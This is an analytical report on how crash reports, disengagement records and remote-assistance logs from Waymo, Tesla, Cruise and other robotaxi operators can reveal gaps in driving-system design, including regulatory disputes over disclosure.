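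Under the old rule, minor events filled much of the record. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, IIHS researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of 736 automated-vehicle crashes to the police. Removing trivial crashes makes sense for a comparison with human drivers, who seldom report them. But it also removes evidence of specification gaps, because the amount of damage has little to do with how informative a crash is. If a car stops for no good reason, a tap on its bumper is as informative as a crash that writes it off.

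Any series of crash counts that spans June 2025 mixes the two rules. Waymo had to combine a federal file under the old rule with one under the new rule for its own safety data, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), and it published a separate explanation of how it did so. Newspaper totals rarely come with such an explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) gives Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County as 69 in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October. The fleet grew over this period, and the count would have risen faster if the rule had not become narrower. The article also treats the fall in Waymo's crashes from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026 as an improvement. Some of it probably is, but the narrower rule would have lowered the 2026 figure even if the cars had driven no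 better.

A national total is harder to give because NHTSA's charts, which run through May 15, 2026, leave out reports where the type of automation is unclear. The agency also warns that the totals in some charts exceed the number of crashes. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. In California, the crash dashboard built by UC Berkeley researchers listed 267 of the year's crashes up to November 19 in San Francisco and 195 in Los Angeles, according to Land Line.

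### When another driver hits a stopped car

The Los Angeles Times reports that 82 of Waymo's 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 happened while the Waymo was stopped. Under the new rule, the count excludes most bumps that caused little damage, so other drivers presumably ran into stopped Waymos more than 82 times.

A specification gap can help cause a crash even when the other driver is at fault, as a driver who runs into a stationary car nearly always is, legally and morally. People follow other cars at distances that are safe only if the car in front behaves roughly as they expect, and they base those expectations on human drivers. Suppose a robotaxi stops abruptly on an open road because a man on the pavement has turned to face the street. The driver behind, who was too close and looking at the radio, hits it and is to blame. But a human driver in front would have lifted off the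 accelerator, seen that the man was only waiting for a friend, and carried on. If the design cannot tell waiting from crossing, it has a gap, and the gap helped cause the crash.

To judge a stop, it helps to ask whether a competent human would have stopped at that place, at that moment and for that long. A category such as "stopped" is too broad to settle this, because it covers both waiting at a red light and halting mid-block for no apparent reason.

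Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. The Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of these, was moving in 13, was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle in six, and had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger in four. The article concludes that Waymo could probably not have prevented most of the 78 crashes, which seems right, at least for the cars at red lights. A search for specification gaps would start with the passenger stops and the yielding, because there the car had a choice about whether and where to stop. It would then look at what the 13 moving cars were doing when they were hit. Crashes caused by a badly judged stop in slow traffic tend to be minor, so a sample of serious crashes would probably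 miss them.

In a federal crash narrative from Los Angeles in November 2025, copied on Platform Aeronaut's site, a Waymo was waiting in a queue at a red light when a car hit it from behind. Any driver would have been stopped there, so the crash provides no evidence about the car's design.

The other is from May of that year. In Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, Waymo describes one of its cars stopped at a green light, at a junction with a freeway on-ramp, because traffic had backed up on the far side. A passenger car hit it from behind. California law forbids drivers to enter a junction they cannot clear, so the Waymo was following a written rule, and many careful people would also have waited. Others would have crept forward once the queue began to move, and the driver behind may have expected the Waymo to do the same.

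Waymo does not say how long the car waited, how much space was left beyond the junction or whether the queue was moving at the moment of impact. If there was no room, the car was right to wait. If there was room for two cars and the queue was already moving, the car may be designed to leave more space than good driving requires, or the software may have misjudged the distance. An analyst would need a few seconds of forward video and the clearance set in the planning software. Similar crashes at other junctions with short exits would also help, but the redacted street names make them hard to find.

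### A cyclist, a siren and a fence

Reports in which the automated vehicle was moving raise different problems. Platform Aeronaut has a narrative in which a Waymo stopped at a stop line, where vegetation hid the pavement to its left, and then moved forward into the junction. A cyclist rode from the pavement into the crosswalk, and the bicycle's front tyre hit the driver's side of the car near the front. The cyclist fell and later told Waymo of a minor injury.

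Waymo deserves credit for mentioning the vegetation, because that detail makes the report worth reading. Learner drivers learn to stop at the line. At a blind corner, that stop satisfies the law but gives them little view, so experienced drivers edge forward and stop again where they can see. A design that requires the first stop but not the second has a specification gap. But the narrative fits other explanations equally well. The car may have been edging forward correctly while the cyclist was going too fast for anyone to avoid. Or the sensors may have detected the cyclist in time, but the software predicted that he would stop at the kerb, which would be a performance insufficiency.

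To choose between these, an analyst would want to know the car's speed from the line to the point of contact, when the cyclist first became visible, and whether the planning software accounted for the possibility that someone might emerge from the hidden stretch of pavement. Only Waymo has the last piece of information, which would settle most of the question.

The Los Angeles Times paraphrases a report in which a Waymo moved over to let an emergency vehicle pass and the emergency vehicle hit it. Nobody was hurt, but the Waymo needed a tow. Drivers learn to pull to the right for a siren, but also to check the mirror first in case the emergency vehicle is already passing on that side. The paraphrase omits which way the Waymo moved, how early it started and which side the emergency vehicle had chosen. If the Waymo's design includes the rule about moving over but no exception for an emergency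 vehicle already passing on the right, it has a gap of priority. If the car misjudged where the siren was, the rule may be fine. The emergency driver may also have made the mistake.

In a July 2025 crash reported by Tesla, a safety monitor riding in the car asked for support because the ADS would not go forward. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour (Electrek, 2026). The crash was a remote-driving error, but the earlier stop may reflect a specification gap. The stop is in the federal record only because a crash followed, and Electrek's account mentions it only as the reason for the call. The account does not establish whether the car faced an obstacle that its design did not provide for, had a failed sensor, or had a sound reason to wait.

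### Withheld narratives and remote drivers

For most of a year the public could not read that report. Tesla was the only ADS operator that marked all its narratives as confidential business information, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Tesla released all 17 in May 2026, and EVWire collected them and calculated an average speed of 5.9 miles per hour. In several, a car, scooter, bus or pedicab ran into a stationary Tesla. Others involve parking manoeuvres or contact with objects in construction zones.

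Electrek judged that the automated system was not at fault in most of these crashes, so the redactions mainly hid accounts of ordinary bumps. They also hid that a remote operator was driving in two of the crashes. Both happened in Austin with no passengers on board, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In the second, in January 2026, a safety monitor had asked for help with navigation, and the operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. While the narratives were confidential, a reader could see from the other fields that a slow-moving Tesla had hit something, and would probably have blamed the software.

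By July 2026 Tesla had filed 22 separate reports. Its report on a Houston crash was the first to list the operator type as remote. Electrek found that the others left that field blank or listed an operator in the vehicle. Someone who filters the public file for remote operators will therefore find only one of Tesla's three known remote-driving crashes. Companies are not allowed to withhold the operator type, so careful coding of that field would have disclosed the remote driving in all three crashes, even without the narratives.

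The order's time window also leaves out some crashes. A crash is reportable if the ADS was engaged within the 30 seconds before it. If a remote operator switches the ADS off, drives for a minute and then hits a barricade, the company seems to have no duty to report the crash, although the problem that made the car request help may be the same as in a reportable crash.

Differences in openness also distort comparisons between companies. Waymo has published hundreds of narratives, so a search for possible gaps will find mostly Waymo's. The same search would have found none of Tesla's in the year Tesla withheld all its narratives, and a count of suspected gaps per company would have made Tesla look better than Waymo.

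### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in downtown San Francisco. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet (Streetsblog NYC, 2026). She survived with serious injuries.

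Cruise explained the second movement in a recall notice the following month. The software had wrongly registered the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to move the car out of the traffic lane before a final stop after that kind of crash. This is usually sensible, because a car standing in a live lane after a minor collision is a danger to others. San Francisco had also been complaining for months about robotaxis that stopped in the road and stayed there.

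The crash was therefore partly due to a performance insufficiency, because the software misclassified the collision and lost track of the pedestrian. It was also due to a specification gap, specifically one of priority. The design lacked a requirement to establish where the person was before moving, and it needed one that overrode the aim of clearing the lane. A human driver who has just hit someone and can no longer see her stays put and gets out to look, because she may be under the car. An engineer could argue, with some force, that no rule was missing, since the car would have stayed where it was if the software had classified the collision correctly. But that argument accepts a design in which the decision to move depended on the type of impact, and better classification would have made the outcome rarer without supplying the missing requirement.

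Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out that the robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian. A reader would have learned that a human driver hit her and the robotaxi could not avoid her, and would reasonably have attributed the crash to the human driver. Waymo's report of the Venice Boulevard crash describes a similar sequence, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and an automated car then became involved. Nothing suggests that Waymo omitted anything, but Cruise's omission is a reason to check whether a crash narrative describes what the automated car did after the first impact.

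Regulators learned of the dragging from video. Cruise staff met with California DMV officials the day after the crash. The DMV later said the footage it saw at that meeting ended at the car's first stop, which Cruise disputed. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the company soon stopped driverless operations across the country. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

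The financial penalties came in 2024, all for what Cruise had failed to disclose. The company agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

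## Remote assistance: what companies log and what they disclose

When a car requests help from a remote worker and then drives on, the only full record is usually the company's own log. These logs are probably the richest record of specification gaps, because many entries show both where the software requested help and what the worker told it to do.

Outsiders cannot read these logs. Most of what the public knows about them comes from letters that seven companies sent in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who was investigating their remote staff. The letters and his office's later report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, describe the procedure in some detail but contain very few numbers.

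### One request, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi stops at a fire hose lying across its lane. Its software has detected a long, low object but cannot classify it with much confidence and has no approved way past it. The car sends a request for help to the company's operations centre.

Companies differ in when their vehicles request remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives an unusual road closure as an example of when one of Aurora's driverless trucks would request help. May Mobility's vehicles send a request before doing anything outside a set of pre-approved driving behaviours. Waymo's cars sometimes send one even when they could confidently proceed, which the company considers a helpful redundancy. One company's vehicle could therefore request assistance on a street where another's would not.

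Waymo's system sends a car's request for help to an available agent whom the company has certified for that type of question. The agent has not been watching the car, so they must first work out what is happening. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request, and its agents can use the exterior cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin. Zoox's agents can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the software's next planned action.

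The agent may confirm a fact (such as whether the car is empty), approve the car's plan, or suggest a different path. In Motional's example, the agent suggests two successive lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area where the car would otherwise have waited. At the hose, an agent might tell the car that the street is closed, approve its plan to stay put, or suggest backing up to the last junction.

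The car does not have to follow the remote agent's answer, and every company assured Markey that its system would ignore dangerous advice. May Mobility's vehicles can also adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo's letter refers to a video in which a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space and rejoined the road at the agent's suggestion.

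The ADS keeps driving and working on the problem while it waits for a remote agent, and Waymo says its cars settle the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Aurora designs its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no answer comes. If Motional's agents cannot resolve a situation, the car remains stopped and the company may send someone to it.

All seven companies keep some record of these exchanges:

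| Company | What remote staff can do | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | A recording of each session, linked to the worker's ID |
| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's proposal or suggest another | Each suggestion, in the vehicle's log; tickets for review; screen recordings of shifts |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | A log of interactions, some of which become training data |
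| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Detailed logs of interactions |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, send commands and, as a last resort, drive | A log of all remote actions, with weekly audits of selected sessions |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | A log of every interaction |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | A recording of all input from agents |

A log of suggestions is of little use without a record of the scene that prompted them. "Agent suggested path B" could be a response to a hose, a parade or a parked van. May Mobility discards the raw data it streams to its agents when the session ends, although its screen recordings may preserve some of what they saw. It deletes logs when their retention periods end. None of the seven companies told Markey how many months or years it keeps these records, so an investigator who learns of a gap a year late may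 find that the early examples have been deleted.

### Where advice ends and driving begins

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose remote staff can take over the driving. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort, after every other intervention has failed. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the system then limits the speed to 10 miles per hour. Elsewhere in the letter, however, Tesla says that direct input can begin only when the car is stationary. Operators can also issue lesser commands, such as a short, slow nudge forwards or backwards, a new destination or a reboot.

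Both of the remote-driving crashes in Austin described earlier happened at speeds within the 10-mile-per-hour limit. The limit makes such crashes less severe but does not prevent them.

Tesla says remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to fetch it. In California, a company that remotely drove a driverless car out of an active lane would have to report the stop as an immobilization. Whether remote staff advise the car or drive it therefore affects what the state learns.

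Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. An agent who decides when a car moves and at what angle is doing something very close to driving, even if the ADS carries out the movement.

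Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who co-wrote the paper on redefining safety, thinks the companies draw the line between guidance and driving in the wrong place. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* responds to testimony that Waymo gave the Senate in early February, before the companies had answered Markey's letters. Waymo had said that its agents provide guidance, which is only "one additional input" for the car. Koopman replies that the accelerator pedal of a modern car is also just one input to a computer, and the person pressing it is still a driver. He argues that if an agent tells a car what colour a traffic light is, the agent has done part of the driving. He adds that an agent's answer about a light's colour contributed to a mishap that Waymo reported.

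He also suggests that a Waymo may drop to SAE Level 2 while it waits for help. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which a human watches the road throughout. That seems doubtful, because a Waymo agent does not supervise the car and cannot brake for it. The traffic light example is harder to dismiss. If the car asked for help because it could not read the signal, it cannot tell whether the agent's answer is wrong, though it can still brake for a van crossing its path. The ability to reject advice therefore gives the car little protection against false information, even though it works well when an agent suggests a path that leads into an obstacle.

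### Seven refusals

Markey sent the companies 14 questions on February 3, 2026. In one, he asked how often their vehicles call on a human, per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of sessions the human's input changes the vehicle's driving plan. No company disclosed how often its staff help.

Waymo, Tesla and May Mobility claimed that the figures were confidential business information or trade secrets. Waymo said disclosing them would give competitors deep insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. Nuro mentioned security and privacy as well. Aurora said only that the frequency varies and that it was confident in its procedures. Zoox gave no figure and did not address the question directly.

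May Mobility also argued, correctly, that companies have no standard definition of such metrics, so their numbers are not comparable and could mislead. One company may count a check for litter on the back seat as a session, while another counts only help given to cars that cannot move. This is a reason not to rank companies by their figures, but it is not a reason to withhold them. If a company stated its definition and published its rate each year, readers could at least see whether that rate was rising or falling.

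Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is not material, because the cars settle most of them without an answer. That is a fair objection to half of Markey's question. It doesn't apply to the other half, which asked only about sessions in which a human changed the plan. Waymo's only argument for withholding that number was confidentiality. It did say that its requests per mile had fallen materially over time, but it gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can check this.

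The trade-secret claim is strongest for detailed breakdowns. A list of the places and situations that trigger a fleet's requests for help is close to a list of what its design cannot handle, so a rival could learn a lot from it, as could someone looking for specification gaps. A single annual rate for the whole fleet would reveal much less.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office argues that companies making bold claims about the safety of their vehicles owe the public an account of how often those vehicles depend on people, and that frequent help would undermine the claim that the cars are autonomous. The case for disclosure is good, but the inference about autonomy is weaker. A cautiously designed vehicle requests help more often than a reckless one, and some Waymo vehicles request help in situations they would have handled correctly without it. The request rate is therefore a poor measure of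 performance, as are the other event rates in these records.

Koopman asks whether the robotaxi and its remote assistants are acceptably safe in combination. Judging that requires knowing how often the assistants make mistakes, as well as how often the cars request help. Markey asked the companies about crashes, disengagements and near misses involving remote assistance. Motional said it had had no such crashes or near misses. Waymo claimed confidentiality, while May Mobility and Zoox referred him to their federal crash reports, which do not cover near misses. Tesla's March 26 letter did not answer the question, although both Austin crashes had already happened.

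### What Waymo's staffing figures show

Readers can use Waymo's published figures to bound some of what it withheld. Waymo's February 17 blog post, *Advice, not control* (2026), says that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, serving a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Each week, the fleet drives over four million miles and provides over 400,000 rides.

A week has 604,800 seconds, so 70 agents on duty around the clock supply about 42.3 million agent-seconds. Dividing by the weekly miles and rides gives:

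70 × 604,800 ÷ 4,000,000 ≈ 10.6 agent-seconds a mile

70 × 604,800 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 106 agent-seconds a ride

Setting aside any rounding in the figure of 70, the true averages must be lower, because the cars drove more than four million miles and agents spend part of their time waiting for requests. The 70 also include Waymo's Event Response Team, whose members deal with collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing.

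This calculation puts an upper limit on the human time the cars can use, but not on the number of requests they send. A request that the car settles before an agent looks at it uses no agent time, so there could be any number of these. For requests that agents answer, the maximum number depends on how long each one takes. At five seconds apiece, the agents would have time for about two a mile. At 30 seconds, they could manage one every three miles or so. The average also doesn't show how the time is spread across rides. One ride stuck behind a fire engine might take up 20 minutes of an agent's time while the next few hundred take none.

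Cruise is the only large operator to have given comparable figures, and it did so under pressure. In November 2023, a month after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise then told CNBC that its cars received remote help every four to five miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars spent 2 to 4 per cent of their time in remote assistance. The company added that cars often opened a session before it was certain they would need one.

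Cruise gave both a frequency and a share of time, so we can estimate the length of a session. If its cars averaged 12 miles per hour including stops, a reasonable assumption for San Francisco, they took 20 to 25 minutes to cover four to five miles. Two to four per cent of that would be between 24 seconds and a minute per session. At the same assumed speed, Waymo's ceiling of 10.6 seconds a mile is about 3.5 per cent of driving time, which is within Cruise's range. Waymo's cars may well need far less help than Cruise's did, but its published figures do not establish this.

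### What a request is evidence of

A request shows that the software detected an ambiguous situation or reached a limit the designers had set. A car that encounters the hose sends a request if it has little confidence in its own classification or cannot find an approved path. If it mistakes the hose for debris with high confidence, it does not send one.

The logs can therefore reveal only the gaps that a system partly detects, not those where it is confidently wrong. This is a serious limitation, because a car that has stopped to request help is usually less likely to do harm than one that carries on. A company that searched only its request log would find many difficult streets but might miss the worst faults in its design.

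Not every request for remote assistance indicates a specification gap. A smeared camera or sun glare can lower a car's confidence about something that its design covers. Sometimes designers deliberately leave a decision to a human, for example by requiring approval before a car crosses a solid line to pass a broken-down truck. The design does cover such situations, though relying on a human is expensive.

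A general instruction to request remote help with anything unrecognized is harder to classify. It gives the car a response to a fire hose even though the designers never considered hoses. Whether this closes the specification gap depends on what the car does while it waits for an answer. If it sits in the path of the next fire engine for 40 seconds, the design still has no provision for getting out of the way.

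Someone with access to the logs could learn a lot by sorting requests by how they ended. If the agent approved the car's own plan, the plan was acceptable and the car lacked only confidence or permission. If the agent replaced the plan, a person saw within seconds that another was better, so the entry is a much stronger lead to a specification gap. Suppose that at 30 street markets, 20 different agents all replaced a plan to wait with a plan to turn round. That many agents are more likely to be applying a rule that the design lacks than to all be impatient.

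Rejected advice is also worth examining. The car was right to hold back in the case of the cyclist in Waymo's video. But if an agent suggested putting two wheels on the kerb to let an ambulance through, and the car rejected the suggestion because it has a rule against mounting kerbs, the rejection would expose a gap of priority.

The least visible entries are the requests that the car resolved without using an agent's answer. Waymo says these are the great majority. Some may have ended well only by luck. A car might stop at the hose and request help, then classify it with high confidence as a seam of tar when the water pressure drops and the hose flattens. The car would then drive on, and the request would close automatically. A company would have to check a sample of these cases against the sensor data to find out how often this happens.

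Motional's is the only letter that gives a figure for what remote-assistance requests involve. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. The company attributes the fall to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. The share could also have fallen because other requests became more frequent. But if the rate of obstacle requests had stayed the same, the rate of all other requests would have had to rise about 141-fold, which is hard to believe. If the rate of other requests had stayed the same instead, the rate of obstacle requests would have fallen by more than 99 per cent. Motional's cars very probably need help with obstacles much less often than they used to.

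This is good evidence that the software changed, but weaker evidence that a specification gap closed, because a car also stops requesting help when its software becomes wrongly confident. To tell which happened, Motional would need to check how its cars now handle the kind of obstacle that used to trigger requests.

### How a human answer can hide a gap or add an error

When a remote agent guides a car around a fire hose, the passenger arrives a minute late and the fire crew keeps working. To an outside observer, the automated system seems to have handled the ride successfully. But its design has not changed, so the next car that encounters a hose will also need help.

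A specification gap lasts until somebody reads the log and treats the entry as a defect. Companies may feel little pressure to do this while remote agents respond quickly and requests are rare. Motional describes one way to close such gaps, which is to train the whole fleet on paths that humans have reviewed. This could supply a missing rule without anyone writing it down. It could also teach the fleet an agent's bad habit, or a path that was right only because of something the sensors did not record, such as a firefighter telling the passenger to go ahead.

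An agent can also introduce an error that the car would not have made alone. Agents see the scene through cameras, usually after it has begun, and have seconds to understand it. Waymo measures their performance by correctness and handling time, and measuring handling time encourages fast answers. The car may accept a wrong answer, as when a Waymo in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

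Markey's office examined network delay as one possible source of such errors. It found average one-way delays of between 100 and 300 milliseconds, and cited research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. For remote assistance, network delay is a small part of the problem. The delay to Waymo's agents is 250 milliseconds abroad and 150 in the United States. The whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds", so a traffic light can change before it ends, even on the fastest connection.

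Markey's office also criticizes Waymo in its report for employing agents without US driving licences. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, although the company trains them on local US road rules. The concern is reasonable where an answer depends on a traffic law that differs between the two countries. A US licence would help less with unwritten rules. No driving test in either country covers how far to stay from a fire hose, and an agent who has never driven in San Francisco may not know how its traffic officers wave cars through, even if the agent lives in the US.

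Whether a log helps to find gaps depends on what the company does after an agent gives a bad answer. May Mobility reviews its database for sessions that agents could have handled better. It turns each one into a training simulation, counsels the agent and, if the problem persists, dismisses them. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. These measures should produce better agents, but they don't address why the car had to ask or why it accepted a wrong answer, and a company that classifies the event as human error may never investigate either. Aurora's procedure is a little broader, since its investigations of user errors can lead to changes in the tools and processes its staff use.

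### What California requires of remote staff

The rules California adopted in April 2026 set licensing qualifications, permits and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, according to a California Legislature analysis. Since July 1, companies with driverless cars have had to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials, which a remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds. Each car needs a two-way voice link so that a firefighter standing beside it can talk to an operator. When officials send an electronic message closing an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

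State senator Dave Cortese thought this was not enough. In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, he says that when a car has no driver, the nearest human is the remote operator. His bill, SB 1246, originally required remote assistants, remote drivers and on-site technicians to be in the United States, with at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. A later version changed the ratio to one to five, according to the California Legislature. Waymo had about one agent for every 43 vehicles in February, so even the looser version would have forced it to hire many more, though not all of those vehicles would have been on the road at once.

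The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the bill would contradict rules the DMV had spent two years preparing. The legislature then softened the bill considerably. Governor Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and its requirements take effect on July 1, 2028.

CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) summarizes the final text and lists no staffing ratio. Companies must instead have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This requirement brings to mind the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when many Waymos sent requests for remote help at once. The location rule now covers only remote drivers, who must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.

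So the law depends on the boundary that Koopman disputes. The July version, described in the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), separated the two roles in much the usual way, by whether the person performs any of the fallback driving in real time. Under that definition, an agent in the Philippines who tells a Waymo the colour of a traffic light is an assistant and can keep working from there.

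The law will also create new records. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), written by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that companies will have to send the DMV quarterly data on immobilizations, obstructions, crashes, fleetwide failures and requests from emergency officials. The department will publish summary statistics for each manufacturer. Ordinary remote assistance sessions are not on the list, so the law will not answer Markey's question about frequency. (Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and says he is working on a federal bill, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.)

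Requests from emergency officials may be more useful for finding specification gaps than a count of remote-assistance sessions would have been. If a firefighter sees a car drive over a hose and the car doesn't request remote assistance, the firefighter can now reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. From July 2028, the company will have to keep data on the call and pass it to the state.

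## How to tell a specification gap from other failures in a record

None of the records described so far has a field for specification gaps, so the reader has to work out which events reveal one. The reader should make that judgment last, after collecting the records, removing duplicates, separating what happened from the company's explanation, and establishing who or what intervened. A reader who starts by classifying can easily end up copying the company's explanation, which is often the only part of a record that mentions a cause.

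### Preparing the records

One crash can produce several reports. Pony.ai reported its October 2021 crash to NHTSA four times, starting 15 days after the event, according to Land Line's *NHTSA investigating autonomous truck tech company following crash*. The company also sent the DMV a collision report and filed a federal recall report in March 2022. Counting each document as a separate crash would give six crashes instead of one. All six documents are worth keeping, because differences between them can show how the company's account developed.

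The opposite mistake is to merge separate events because their descriptions match. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 different descriptions among the 6,584 disengagements in California's reports for 2023, or about one for every 21 events. Companies fill in templates, so identical wording is not evidence that two entries describe the same event. Matching by date, place and vehicle identification number is safer, but it can still fail with the old disengagement reports. These give the type of road but no address, so two entries for the same car on the same day may be impossible to tell apart.

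Comparing different kinds of record also exposes omissions. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) found that companies' disengagement reports omitted some of the disengagements mentioned in California's crash reports.

The next step is to split each record into two columns, one for what happened and one for the explanation. A good test for the first column is whether a bystander with a video camera could have confirmed the statement. In a 2023 entry that Ward reproduces, a safety driver took over "upon judging that vehicle was too close to road/lane boundary". That belongs in the first column, with a note that the distance is the driver's estimate. The entry continues, "Root cause: object, lane detection or other issue." This is an explanation, and "or other issue" leaves every cause open. Words such as "discrepancy" and "unwanted" are also explanations, even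 when a company includes them in its account of the facts.

Recording when each explanation was given, and by whom, helps in weighing it. An engineer's guess on the evening of a crash deserves less weight than a finding from months of investigation, though the company may have had legal advice on how to phrase the finding.

The last preparatory step is to establish who or what intervened. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) found that test drivers started 82 per cent of the 9,511 California disengagements in its main comparison, and the system started the rest. In the paper's table, the stated cause of 71 per cent of the drivers' takeovers was a problem in the automated system. This casts doubt on the paper's explanation that drivers took over because they were uncomfortable or did not trust the car. A human takeover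 is therefore poor evidence that the human was merely nervous.

Knowing who intervened is more useful for working out what the system had detected. If the ADS handed over control, it had detected a problem. If the driver took over without an alert, the ADS had probably detected nothing, or detected the problem too late. Takeovers without an alert are therefore the better place to look for gaps in which the ADS has high confidence in a wrong decision.

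### Six classes and the questions that decide them

Most events fall into six classes. Each class has a question that determines whether an event belongs to it, but answering most of these questions requires data missing from public records.

| Class | Deciding question | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test driver's caution or test protocol | If the driver had done nothing, would the car have driven acceptably? | The car's planned path, a simulation of the next few seconds, the test plan |
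| Another road user's error | Would a competent human in the car's place have had the same trouble? | Video, and the other party's speed and path |
| Malfunction | Did any part fail to do what its builders built it to do? | Fault codes, software version, behaviour of other cars with the same software |
| Situation misperceived or mispredicted | If the software had read the scene correctly, would the car have behaved well? | The objects the car detected and the paths it predicted for them, checked against video |
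| Situation absent from the design | Did the designers provide for this kind of situation at all? | Requirements, list of object types, test scenarios, training data |
| Rule missing, wrong or wrongly ranked | Which rule produced the behaviour, and what should have overridden it? | The planner's log of the options it considered and rejected |

The last two classes are specification gaps. They differ from malfunctions and misreadings in that the vehicle would have done the same thing even if every sensor and component had worked perfectly, because the fault is in the design.

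The question gives wrong answers unless "perfectly" means that each part met all its requirements. By that standard, a car that drives over a fire hose because its list of object types doesn't include hoses has a specification gap, even though perfect perception in the everyday sense would have recognized the hose. A failure to recognize an object counts as a misreading only if the object is on the list.

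The two classes of gap overlap a little, but a useful way to separate them is to check whether the design represents the situation at all. A street closed by cones is an unmodelled situation if the car's design has no representation of such closures. If the car recognizes the closure but ranks "follow the planned route" above "stay out of closed streets", the gap is a badly ranked rule.

Caution is the class that people assign too readily. Uber used the description "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", which Zhang and colleagues include among their sample entries. It seems to settle the matter, but a driver who brakes just before a hose is taking a precaution and is also right. The class is correct only if the car would have stopped by itself, and someone has to simulate that. The simulation depends on assumptions about how other people on the street would have reacted, and the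 company chooses them. Test protocol is easier to establish, because a planned takeover should appear in the test plan. (A test driver's own slip, such as knocking the wheel, can go in this class as well.)

Another road user's error doesn't rule out a specification gap. Song and colleagues analysed 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019 and grouped them by the order of events. In a group of 13 they call "hesitation", a typical car stopped, moved forward and stopped again before another road user hit it. They also suggest that cars hit just after they set off or slowed down may have surprised the people around them. The other party may have been at fault in all of these crashes, but a car that repeatedly stops and starts at a junction may still lack a rule about continuing into a gap in traffic once it has started to move.

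It is better to classify each link in a chain of events separately than to give the whole chain one label. For the 2023 Cruise crash, one entry should cover the misreading of the impact and another the missing requirement to locate the pedestrian before moving. Someone who wants a single count can then choose a primary cause, as long as the other links stay on file.

"Cannot tell" is the right answer when the record leaves open a question whose answer would change the class. The answer should list the alternatives and the missing evidence, as in "misread scene or missing rule; need the list of detected objects". Outsiders will often have to give this answer. Ward describes a project that tried to turn disengagement reports up to 2022 into simulated test scenarios. The project found the reports very repetitive, and many contained too little information to reconstruct the situation. A report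 with so little information also can't show whether the design provided for the situation.

Outsiders can sometimes infer part of the design. If many cars running the same software make the same mistake in different places, in good light and with no fault codes, a missing rule becomes more likely. A company's description of its fix can also help, since a new rule suggests that there was no adequate rule before.

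### What published studies counted

Several researchers have classified California's disengagements by cause, but none set out to find specification gaps. Their results also reflect the cars and reporting habits of earlier years.

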